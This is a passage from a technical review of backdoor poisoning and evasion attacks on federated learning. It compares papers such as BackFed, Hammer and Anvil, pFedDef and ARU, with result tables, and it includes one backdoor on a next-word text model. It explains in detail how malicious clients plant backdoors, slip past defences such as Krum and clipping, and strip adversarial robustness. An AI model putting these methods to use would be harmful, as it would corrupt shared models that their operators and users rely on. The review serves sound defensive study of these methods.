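Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found the attack harder to carry out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person, and selected 30 clients per round. In most tests, the attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 particular people as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s, so their training worked against the backdoor.

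Without a defence, the attack's success depended mainly on how many clients were malicious. It worked well when 3.3 per cent of clients (about 112) were malicious, an average of one per round, and much less well below 1 per cent. Adding more people's 7s to the target set made the backdoor harder to plant.

Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping, in which the server scales down any update whose norm exceeds a set limit. They assumed the attacker knew the limit and trained its update to stay within it. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model as well weakened the backdoor considerably.

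Clipped updates can still build up a backdoor over many rounds unless honest training undoes it. In this experiment, the honest clients' correctly labelled 7s undid it, so the result doesn't show that clipping would stop a backdoor whose trigger honest clients never see. Sun and colleagues also note that a better attack might exist within the same limit, especially if the attacker can plan over several rounds.

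### Small coordinated changes

An attacker can avoid long updates. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) have malicious clients all use the same shift, kept within the normal variation between honest updates, much as in the earlier trimmed-mean example. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates, since it can estimate the variation from its own clients' data.

The attack planted backdoors in models for handwritten digits and small colour photographs without lowering their accuracy, even though fewer than a quarter of the clients were malicious. The clients all drew their data from the same distribution, which should favour the defender because it keeps honest updates close together. More varied data would make malicious updates harder to detect. However, the malicious clients took part in every round, which a compromised phone in a large system could not do.

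### Edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested edge-case backdoors on photographs, handwriting and text. These backdoors target natural inputs that are rare in the honest data, such as the Southwest Airlines planes mentioned earlier, so honest training seldom corrects them. Versions of the attack got past norm clipping, Krum and the geometric median. The backdoor weakened as more honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs. This helps explain why their results differ from those of Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients had such examples from the start.

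As in the digit experiment of Karimireddy and colleagues, the defence harmed honest clients with rare data. Wang and colleagues found that Krum and a variant that keeps several updates tended to exclude these clients even though their data were correctly labelled. The global model then learns little from them and stays weak on the inputs that an edge-case attacker would choose.

### One benchmark for many attacks

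These early papers used different data, attackers and measures, so their success rates are hard to compare. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. In its main image test, each client has a different mixture of ten classes of small colour photographs. The model trains without attackers for 2,000 rounds and reaches 74 per cent accuracy. The server then runs another 300 clean rounds with each defence so that training can adjust to it.

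The attack lasts 300 rounds. Ten of the 100 clients are malicious and ten clients are selected per round, so an average round contains one malicious client. That client adds the trigger to 20 of the 64 images in each training batch and relabels them. About 3 per cent of the images used in an average round are therefore poisoned.

The table gives mean attack success rates (in per cent) over the last 30 rounds of the attack, from the first version of the paper (July 2025). The fixed trigger is a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The A3FL and IBA attacks use optimised triggers that adapt to the global model. In the last column, the malicious clients act in only one round and scale up their updates.

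| Rule | Fixed trigger | Edge case | A3FL | IBA | Fixed trigger, one scaled round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
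| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |

The trimmed mean failed against repeated attacks with a fixed trigger, while Krum did well. Dao and colleagues say the trimmed mean and the median failed because only a small share of the images was poisoned, which left malicious updates only slightly different from honest ones. Clipping did little for a similar reason, since it shortens only unusually long updates and the malicious ones were of ordinary length.

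The order reversed when attackers scaled up their updates in a single round. Large updates are easy to trim or clip, and the trimmed mean held the success rate to 0.8 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for Krum. Dao and colleagues suggest that Krum treated the scaled updates as typical because they lay close to one another. That would require the updates to have been very similar before scaling, because multiplying two updates by ten also multiplies the distance between them by ten. Krum's failure also depended on the task, as the same kind of attack succeeded against it only 0.6 per cent of the time on handwriting from 3,550 people.

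On the handwriting data, Krum held the fixed trigger to 0.2 per cent but let the edge-case backdoor reach 96.5 per cent, slightly above the 91.6 per cent with plain averaging. Dao and colleagues describe Krum as reliable against repeated attacks, but their figures support this only for some triggers. Their attackers also do not know the aggregation rule, so they do not try to get their updates selected.

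### Why the comparison with averaging is uncertain

In the first column, a trimmed mean seems to do worse than no defence, with an attack success rate of 82.6 per cent against 58.2. The server learning rate may explain some or all of this difference. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for defences that involve one, so the server moves the model only a tenth of the way along the combined update. The paper does not make clear whether the median, the trimmed mean and Krum ran at the same rate as averaging.

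In a separate test with plain averaging, a higher rate made the fixed trigger more successful during the attack but also made the model forget it faster afterwards. The main results show the same pattern. With averaging, the success rate peaked at 70.5 per cent and the backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack. With the trimmed mean, the success rate peaked at 94.6 per cent, but the backdoor lasted only 20 rounds. The pattern did not hold on the handwriting data, where the lifespans were almost equal, at 48 and 49 rounds.

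The trimmed mean failed to stop the fixed trigger, but these figures don't show that trimming helped the attacker. Testing that would require running both rules at the same learning rate.

### Optimised triggers

An optimised trigger is easier for the model to learn than a fixed one because it already resembles the target class, whereas a fixed trigger requires the attacker to teach an arbitrary association between a patch and a class. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) argue in *A3FL* that earlier triggers were less successful and less durable because attackers either fixed them in advance or fitted them only to their local data and model. A3FL accounts for how the global model changes during training. IBA instead trains a second network to generate the change to each image.

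IBA reached 100 per cent success on colour photographs with averaging and with every robust rule in the table except one. Poisoning accounts for only part of this success, because the trigger already worked on many images before the poisoning began. No aggregation rule can filter out a weakness that a model trained without poisoning already has. Small greyscale images of handwriting leave less room for a trigger, and on these A3FL reached only 60.1 per cent with plain averaging, although IBA still reached 97.6.

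The robust learning rate is the exception in the table. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2021) proposed this rule in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. The server checks whether clients agree on the direction each parameter should move, and reverses the step for parameters where too few agree. Dao and colleagues suggest that the rule may break the link between the target class and the features the trigger exploits.

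The attack's success rate under this rule was low on average but varied widely between rounds. With every type of trigger, the rate on colour photographs reached 100 per cent in at least one round. An operator who released the model from such a round would release a working backdoor. The rule also made ordinary training much less effective. A handwriting model that Dao and colleagues trained from scratch with it, without attackers, reached 27.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.8 per cent for plain averaging.

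### How long a backdoor lasts

The success rate at the end of an attack matters less if the backdoor soon disappears. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) points out that attackers usually control a few clients for a limited time, after which aggregation gradually dilutes their contribution.

In BackFed, training continues for 300 rounds after the attack. On colour photographs, the backdoor with a fixed trigger lasted 6 rounds with the median and 70 with the geometric median. IBA's backdoor lasted 299 rounds with averaging and with every robust rule in the table except the robust learning rate. The test ended at about that point, so this backdoor may last much longer.

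A backdoor with a lifespan of zero can still work. With averaging, the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of zero because its success rate was 46.6 per cent when the attack ended, already below the 50 per cent threshold. On handwriting it started at 91.6 per cent and lasted 198 rounds, four times as long as the fixed trigger. Dao and colleagues explain that honest training easily erodes the memorised link between a patch and a class, whereas ordinary data disturb the features of rare natural inputs less.

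Backdoors in text models also persisted. In one test, attackers controlled a tenth of the clients and used model replacement for 200 rounds to teach a next-word model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95 per cent for the next 200 rounds. The same was true of a model that classified the sentiment of tweets. Neither test included a robust aggregation rule.

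Some attacks are designed to make the backdoor last. Neurotoxin, for example, puts it into weights that honest training rarely changes. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. If their data differ, they choose different weights and together disturb more of the weights that honest clients use. Earlier evaluations had often given all attackers the same data set. Attacks that split a trigger among several clients also turned out to rely on the assumption that all the attackers take part together.

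### Errors in the attack code

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the published code for several attacks. Most of the implementations added the trigger after preprocessing steps such as rescaling, although a real attacker can alter only the original image. The A3FL code allowed poisoned pixel values from −2 to 2 when the valid range was 0 to 1, so the trigger could be much stronger than any real image permits. Correcting this made the attack significantly less effective.

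The Neurotoxin code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so the result could reflect memorised examples. In another attack, 3DFed, an error in calculating distances weakened the defence that the attack was supposed to beat.

The abstract of the revised BackFed paper draws a stronger conclusion from the code review, stating that such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks. It adds that several popular methods do poorly under standard conditions, and that most attacks take so long to train that a server could exclude the malicious clients by setting a deadline. IBA, for instance, makes malicious clients keep training their trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate. A deadline would also exclude honest clients with slow devices.

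### What filtering costs honest clients

BackFed's handwriting data come from thousands of people with different writing styles, so they are a good test of whether filters can tell unusual clients from malicious ones. In rounds with no attacker, FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction and rejects those outside the main group, flagged 39 per cent of honest updates, and another filter, BackdoorIndicator, flagged 99 per cent. A model trained with BackdoorIndicator reached 61.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.8 per cent with plain averaging.

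Even knowing the exact number of attackers may not help. Dao and colleagues tested a filter that is a version of Krum and keeps several updates. They gave it the number of malicious updates in every round, and it rejected exactly that many. On colour photographs with a fixed trigger, 83 per cent of the rejected updates were malicious. On handwriting with an edge-case backdoor, only 2 per cent were, so the filter accepted nearly all the malicious updates.

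Good detection doesn't guarantee protection either. On colour photographs, the same filter caught 82 per cent of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, but the attack still had a 100 per cent success rate. The attackers would have sent about 300 updates over the 300 rounds, so roughly 55 would have got through. The trigger also worked on many images without any poisoning.

An average success rate can also hide harm to particular clients. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) measured the effect on each honest client separately. When 0.5 per cent of clients were malicious, a backdoor succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time for 15 per cent of honest clients, despite robust training. If a backdoor worked 70 per cent of the time for those clients and never for the rest, its average success rate across honest clients would be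 10.5 per cent.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested a much better-informed attacker than BackFed did. The attacker knows the aggregation rule and all its settings, and it sees every honest update before sending its own. This makes it close to the Byzantine client that theorems assume.

The main experiment had 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, and used the same colour photographs as BackFed. The attack depended on the type of defence. If a defence rejects unusual updates, the attacker looks for the strongest backdoor that it will still accept. If a defence only limits each client's influence, the attacker uses all the influence allowed. Fenaux and colleagues consider a defence broken once the attack reaches 50 per cent success.

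| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% |

Median of means averages updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages. A version that repeats this with several random groupings did no better. Multi-Metrics scores updates with three distance measures and keeps the most typical 30 per cent. FLAME combines its filter with clipping and noise, so it isn't strictly a single defence.

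The result for Krum contrasts sharply with BackFed, where Krum held the fixed trigger to 5.1 per cent with ten times as many malicious clients in total. The experiments differ in several ways, but the attacker's knowledge is probably the main reason for the different results. An attacker who can see the honest updates can easily calculate in advance which malicious updates Krum would select.

### Filtering followed by fine-tuning

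Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones. Filters and robust rules should catch attacks that deviate a lot. Fine-tuning, in which the server trains the combined model further on clean data, should remove backdoors that deviate only a little. An attacker facing just one of these defences can choose a deviation that the defence handles badly. If the server uses both, the attacker needs an update that deviates little enough to pass the filter but enough to survive fine-tuning, and such an update may not exist.

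The experiments covered six combinations. They limited the size of each training step because existing fine-tuning methods used high learning rates that often destroyed the model. Three combinations withstood all eight malicious clients, as the next table shows.

| First defence, followed by fine-tuning | Malicious clients needed to break it | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
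| FLAME | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

The success rates for the three combinations that withstood the attack were measured with eight malicious clients. They also withstood it when clients had different mixtures of classes, and on a simpler task with handwritten digits.

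"Held" means only that the success rate stayed below 50 per cent. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of triggered images still produced the attacker's answer. Older attacks that didn't adapt to the defence had success rates of only 3 to 4 per cent against the same combination, so the adaptive attack left a partial backdoor. The three combinations also had clean accuracy 5 to 10 percentage points lower than the 84.6 per cent of an undefended model under attack.

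All three successful combinations begin with a defence that discards suspicious updates, whereas the three that failed begin with one that only limits their influence. The theory in *Hammer and Anvil* does not fully explain this difference. It holds that any filter or robust rule removes the backdoor once the malicious updates deviate far enough. Clipping is a counterexample, because it shortens a very long update to exactly the permitted length, and a malicious update of that length was enough to plant a backdoor. The attack on median of means also succeeded with very large updates.

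The paper calls its claims propositions and corollaries but supports them with informal arguments instead of proofs. The claims also describe an attack only by its distance from the honest updates. That isn't enough, because a change to one weight can plant a backdoor while a change of the same size elsewhere does nothing, as the corner-pixel example in an earlier section shows.

One of the informal propositions is that the best attack against a filter is also the best attack against that filter combined with fine-tuning, so the attacks in the combined tests were designed to beat the filter. An attacker might do better by choosing a backdoor that fine-tuning disturbs as little as possible, even if it deviates less from honest updates. Until someone tries this, the results don't show that the combinations would hold against every fully informed attacker.

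Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 individual existing defences but ran only seven of the attacks. They expect the other six to succeed because the defences they target resemble, or include, ones already broken. This is plausible, but four of those six defences are filters published in 2025, and the experiments don't show how many malicious clients it would take to beat those filters.

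### Clean data and access to individual updates

Fine-tuning requires the server to have clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. In the main experiment, the server had 2,000 images, or 4 per cent of the training set, slightly fewer than the average client's 2,400. More data brought little improvement. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data, or data from volunteers or a trusted client. That may be realistic for a group of hospitals that all trust one member, but clean data is harder to get for a phone keyboard, where the useful text is private. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data at all, because collecting it would conflict with the purpose of federated learning.

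The server can't measure the attack success rate while fine-tuning, because it doesn't know the trigger. Fenaux and colleagues therefore keep the version of the model with the highest clean accuracy. In their tests on colour photographs, with one to eight malicious clients, an evaluator who knew the trigger and wanted the best accuracy with a success rate below 50 per cent would always have chosen the same version.

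The three successful combinations also require examining each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Norm clipping is easier to use with secure aggregation, because a client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is short enough without revealing the update. However, clipping combined with fine-tuning failed once four of the 20 clients were malicious.

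## Experiments with attacks made only at test time

The defences in the previous section all act on clients' updates or the model's weights. An evasion attacker can succeed without tampering with either. The attacker trains honestly in every round, keeps a copy of the model, and later searches for inputs that make that copy fail.

### How gradients point to a harmful change

During training, a client computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights to lower it. An evasion attack keeps the weights $w$ fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels to raise it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from an input $x_0$ with true class $y$ and repeats

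$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(w;x_t,y)\big)\big].$$

The sign gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest input within a fixed distance of $x_0$.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who changes every number by 8/255, about 0.03, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.96. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically move the score by only 0.017. A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so the attacker takes several small steps.

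Any client that the server has selected already has the $w$ that this requires. An outsider has to train a substitute model and hope that the real one makes the same mistakes. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack by one client on another an internal evasion attack. Its example is a client that uses its copy of a shared spam filter to write messages that get past the other clients' filters.

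A robust aggregation rule has nothing to filter in these attacks, because the attacker's updates are honest. The attacker searches for adversarial examples on its own device after training, where the server can't observe it. Excluding the client at that point wouldn't help, since it already has the model.

### Federated adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights that do well under the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each example:

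$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(w;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

*FAT* (2020) introduced the federated version, in which each client uses its local model to attack its own examples, trains on the results with their correct labels, and sends its update as usual. A ten-step attack requires ten extra gradient computations per example, which can be too many for a small device. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain–computer interfaces, therefore uses a single step.

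Kim, Madaan and colleagues divided small colour photographs among 40 clients so that each client had different data, then had every client attack every other. The personalised method, FedEM, trains three shared models and gives each client its own weighted mix of them. With adversarial training, clients perturbed half of their data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Clean inputs | Attacked by another client | Attacked by an outsider |
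|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| One shared model, adversarial training | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Personalised | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Personalised, adversarial training | 66 | 48 | 62 |
| Each client alone | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| Each client alone, adversarial training | 30 | 28 | 28 |

Without adversarial training, the attacker gained little from taking part, since an outsider's attack also fooled the shared model almost every time. With adversarial training, the model withstood most outside attacks but got only 30 per cent of inputs right when another client attacked. On a task of detecting fake news, adversarial training raised accuracy under outside attack from 25 to 61 per cent, but accuracy under attack by another client stayed at zero. The outsider's substitute model was trained with plain federated averaging, so an outsider who trained one adversarially might succeed more often.

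More recent results look better, but they come from a weaker attack. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the attacker used its own locally trained model to attack other clients, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. When clients had similar data, an undefended image classifier scored 94.5 per cent on clean photographs and under 1 per cent under attack. With adversarial training, it scored 93.5 per cent on clean photographs and 78 to 84 per cent under four attacks. These attacks have to carry over from one model to another, so the scores don't show how accurate the defended model would be if the attacker had an exact copy of it.

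Xiong and colleagues also tested a defence that combines adversarial training with a learned filter added to each client's input. On the same task, it raised accuracy under attack by another one to two percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

### When clients hold different data

In Xiong and colleagues' tests, adversarial training worked much less well when clients had different mixtures of classes. Clean accuracy on the colour photographs fell from 93.5 to 86.1 per cent, and accuracy under attack fell to between 45 and 49 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack fell from 43–54 to 27–33 per cent. The difference in mixtures may not account for the whole drop, because clients with different mixtures also made three passes over their data per round instead of one.

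*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) found that adversarial training gave poor accuracy on both clean and attacked photographs when each client had data from only one class. Giving all clients a shared subset of the data improved both accuracies significantly. In *RobQFL* (2025), which studies federated learning with quantum models, sorting the data by class cut the model's robustness by about half. With the data sorted this way, models trained without adversarial training consistently did best.

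Kim, Madaan and colleagues saw the opposite trend with a single shared model. As clients' data became more alike, clean accuracy rose but accuracy under attack by another client fell. Their attacker had the victim's exact model, while Xiong and colleagues' attacker had a locally trained variant, so the two results may not conflict, though neither experiment isolates the cause.

Differences between clients could also hinder an attacker, because their models move apart during local training. Xiong and colleagues try to prove this. Suppose the attacker $A$ and the victim $V$ differ only in their mix of classes, and let $D=\sum_c|p_V(c)-p_A(c)|$, where $p(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in a client's data. $D$ is 0 for identical mixes and 2 for clients with no class in common. Both start the round from the same global model. If they take $\tau$ local steps with learning rate $\gamma$, and no gradient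 is longer than $C$, their losses on the same perturbed input differ by at most about

$$\gamma\,\tau\,C^2 D,$$

ignoring the way an early difference grows in later steps. When this is small, an input that fools the attacker's model should also fool the victim's. The theorem as printed adds the class differences without taking absolute values, so they always cancel to zero, but the experiments use absolute values.

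A large $D$ loosens the bound but doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. In the experiments, the difference in loss tended to grow with $D$, with a rank correlation above 0.4 on one data set and above 0.5 on the other. But differences between clients' data gave undefended models no useful protection, and their accuracy under attack stayed below 1 per cent.

### Attacks between personalised models

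Personalisation lets clients train together without giving an attacker the victim's exact model. In the table above, combining personalisation with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by another client from 30 to 48 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. On photographs of celebrities, the same combination, which Kim, Madaan and colleagues call pFedDef, raised accuracy under attack from 18 to 35 per cent without lowering clean accuracy. A simpler form of personalisation, in which each client trains the finished shared model further on its own data, also made attacks less effective, but too much of this training reduced clean accuracy.

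The attacker still has all three of the shared models that make up a personalised model and lacks only the victim's mixing weights. Because the weights add up to one, it has to guess only two numbers. Kim, Madaan and colleagues tested cooperating attackers who averaged the perturbations that worked against their own mixes. Averaging made attacks on ordinary personalised models more successful, but pFedDef withstood it. An attacker might do better by searching for one perturbation that works against many possible mixes.

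Personalisation can also make training harder to protect. Kim, Madaan and colleagues note that robust aggregation rules may not work with their method, because the server combines several models at once.

### How malicious clients can undo adversarial training

The honest clients' perturbed examples protect the model only if aggregation preserves their effect. *Lorica* (2025) points out that most methods for federated adversarial training assume that all clients are honest. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) considered malicious clients who form a majority in some rounds and secretly replace the robust model with a weaker one. Its defence calculates whether any permitted change to an input could alter the model's answer, and uses the results to detect tampering.

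Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, showed that a minority of malicious clients can make a model easy to evade while keeping its clean accuracy high. They call the attack ARU. In an experiment with 40 clients and small colour photographs, adversarial training gave 80.5 per cent accuracy on clean inputs and 42.7 per cent under attack. One client then used model replacement to substitute a model trained without adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell to 0.4 per cent, but clean accuracy rose to 85.0 per cent, so an operator who monitored only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement.

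An attacker wouldn't normally have a suitable replacement model but can make one from the global model. The malicious clients perturb their own examples, label them with the wrong classes the model predicts, and train on them for five rounds. Five more rounds on ordinary examples restore most of the clean accuracy. Between one and five clients could remove the robustness this way, although a model trained on very few clients' data overfitted and was less accurate on clean inputs.

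Robust aggregation stopped the single-round attack. Accuracy under attack was 42.3 per cent with the trimmed mean and 41.6 per cent with the median, close to the level before the attack. The malicious clients then spread the change over many rounds, moving only part of the way towards their model in each. The next table gives accuracy under attack after 20 such rounds, during which clean accuracy stayed between 78 and 83 per cent. The last column is for a hybrid rule that uses the median for five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean for the others.

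| Malicious clients (of 40) | Values trimmed at each end | Share of the distance per round | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

In every row, the server trimmed fewer values than there were attackers, so the trimmed mean's guarantee did not apply. In a more informative test with 50 clients and 100 classes of photographs, the server trimmed ten values at each end, enough for the ten attackers, but slow changes still reduced robustness somewhat. The median generally remained robust until more than half the clients were malicious, although its robustness fell slightly before that point.

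Kim, Li and colleagues favour the trimmed mean and the hybrid because they consider the median worse for privacy. But the trimmed mean, like the median, requires sorting the values that individual clients send, so secure aggregation would prevent the use of either.

A bound on honest loss is more useful against this attack than against a rare trigger, because honest clients here train on perturbed inputs and a model that fails on them has a high honest loss. If half the examples are perturbed, the average error based on the test figures above is about 38 per cent for the robust model and 57 per cent for its replacement.

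The median has a different weakness when only some clients have the resources for adversarial training. In one test without malicious clients, 15 of the 40 clients produced all the perturbed examples. Robustness was 20 per cent lower with the median and 14 per cent lower with the trimmed mean than when the same number of examples was split evenly among all clients. The median follows the majority of clients, which in this test did no adversarial training.

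ARU makes it harder to separate training-time attacks from test-time attacks. The malicious clients act during training but plant no trigger, and anyone can then exploit the model with an ordinary evasion attack, even if they had no part in the training. A low score under evasion can therefore result from earlier tampering. A defender with some labelled data can detect the loss of robustness by running evasion attacks on the model, which doesn't require knowing a secret trigger.

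### Triggers without poisoning

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that a small change to the weights can turn an evasion attack into a backdoor. The BackFed tests of IBA showed that a trigger can also work without any change to the weights.

In *NI-GDBA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed an attack of this kind for models that classify graphs, such as molecules made up of atoms and bonds. All clients train honestly. Each malicious client then uses the finished model to train a generator that makes small changes to a graph, and the attackers combine their changes in one input. The researchers call this a backdoor attack in the paper's title, although no client plants a backdoor during training.

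*Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared NI-GDBA with attacks that poison the training data, using six graph data sets with two classes each. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, NI-GDBA had a success rate of 100 per cent on three data sets, 66 and 59 per cent on two others, and 12 per cent on the last.

Their own attack, FedShift, combines both approaches. Before training, malicious clients alter some of their graphs to resemble the target class but keep the correct labels. After training, they use the finished model to search for stronger changes, starting from the earlier ones. FedShift succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time on every data set. In a separate test with a small amount of poisoning, the average success rate was 61 per cent without the final search and 86 per cent with it. That test did not include the same search on an unpoisoned model, so it doesn't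 show how much the poisoning contributed.

The results with Krum suggest that poisoning adds little to an attack when training uses a robust rule. Liu and colleagues report these results as a score that combines the attack's success rate with the model's clean accuracy. On all six data sets, FedShift's score was within 0.04 of NI-GDBA's.

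## What the surveys of federated backdoors establish

Surveys bring together results like those in the last two sections, which are hard to compare because researchers chose different attackers, data and measures. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) covers only backdoors and compares 16 attacks and 16 defences. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) is much broader and includes backdoors as one of ten security threats, along with others such as radio jamming. Lian and colleagues focus on backdoors that several clients plant together, and add their own experiments.

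| Survey | Scope | Selection of papers | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Federated backdoors | No stated procedure for attacks and defences | Most defences stop only known attacks, under strong assumptions |
| Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Security and privacy | 59 search queries; 217 papers kept out of 2,002 screened | No single defence covers every threat |
| Lian and colleagues | Backdoors planted by several clients | Search of three databases, then citations; 19 attack studies | Earlier work credited split triggers with the effect of extra attackers |

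How each survey selected papers affects the conclusions it can support. Nguyen and colleagues describe a keyword search for earlier surveys but not for attacks and defences, so a reader can't tell which of those they left out. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues required an impact score above 5, which probably reflects how much attention a paper received more than the quality of its experiments. Lian and colleagues searched for a few exact phrases, such as "distributed backdoor", and could not get the full text of eight relevant reports. They used language models to help screen papers and checked every decision to include a study, but no second person independently repeated the first screening.

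Lian and colleagues list four other surveys from 2024 to 2026. One covers wireless networks, and another focuses on heterogeneity. A third follows a backdoor through its life cycle, and the fourth compares clients that hold different people's records with clients that hold different facts about the same people.

### Shared classifications

The surveys all distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues subdivide data poisoning by trigger type. Semantic attacks relabel natural inputs, while artificial attacks add a pattern to them. The pattern may be the same for every malicious client, split among them, or optimised separately for each. Model poisoning may change all the parameters, as model replacement does, or only some, as Neurotoxin does. Most recent attacks combine data and model poisoning, because honest updates soon dilute a backdoor that relies on poisoned data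 alone.

Nguyen and colleagues sort defences by stage. Before aggregation, the server looks for malicious updates and removes them or reduces their weight. During aggregation, it limits their influence, for example by taking a median or by clipping updates and adding noise. After aggregation, it repairs the model, for instance by pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean data. Dao and colleagues use the same stages and add a category for defences that run on the clients.

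Some defences can be classed under more than one of these stages. Nguyen and colleagues place Krum before aggregation because it discards updates, while Dao and colleagues place it during aggregation because it replaces the average. They also disagree about FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. The stage therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a defence will perform. In the tests of Fenaux and colleagues, fine-tuning worked well after defences that discard suspicious updates and badly after those that only limit their influence.

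Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues instead group defences by technique, with categories such as robust aggregation, pruning and adversarial training. They use "Byzantine" as an umbrella term that includes backdoors.

### What the surveys conclude about robust aggregation

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that defences applied during aggregation mainly resist attacks on convergence. They keep poisoned updates in the combination, so a large share of such updates can still affect the model. Among filters, a version of Krum that keeps several updates fails against edge-case backdoors when clients hold different data, and many filters assume that either honest or malicious clients resemble one another.

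Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues find that robust aggregation and anomaly detection cover the widest range of threats, but don't consider them sufficient alone. This agrees with the theory and experiments described earlier. However, they list evasion among the attacks that robust aggregation addresses, which is misleading because an evasion attacker can train honestly.

They suggest pairing the trimmed mean with pFedDef, which combines personalisation with adversarial training, to resist both poisoning and evasion. Kim, Madaan and colleagues, who developed pFedDef, warned that robust aggregation rules may not work with it. A table that matches defences to threats can't show whether two defences are compatible.

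Nguyen and colleagues warn that secure aggregation can make a system more vulnerable to poisoning, because it hides individual updates. They also call for attacks that need fewer malicious clients, tests with physical triggers and more work on data other than images. They suggest combining defences from different stages, as Fenaux and colleagues later did. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that no standard framework exists for testing defences across different threats. BackFed fills this gap only for backdoors.

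### Why success rates from different papers do not add up

A survey can show the range of methods and which findings recur. It can also identify missing tests without comparing success rates. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found no defence that researchers had tested against triggers optimised separately for each malicious client, or against attacks that poison only some of the parameters.

Surveys are less reliable when they rank methods. Nguyen and colleagues compare two studies in which one client in ten was malicious. Against most defences, backdoors succeeded less than 75 per cent of the time in the study on images and more than 95 per cent of the time in the study on text. They conclude that backdoors are generally easier to stop in image models. But the two studies had to use different models and triggers, so the type of data may not explain the difference.

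Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues likewise put figures from several studies side by side. They report that pruning cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.7 to 2 per cent, and that pFedDef improved robustness by roughly 60 per cent. The 60 per cent is apparently a relative gain, since accuracy under attack rose from 30 to 48 per cent in the original experiment.

Lian and colleagues chose not to pool success rates because the studies they reviewed measured attack success in different ways. One had malicious clients take part in every round of a repeated attack, another measured success after the attackers had left, and a third averaged success rates over clients.

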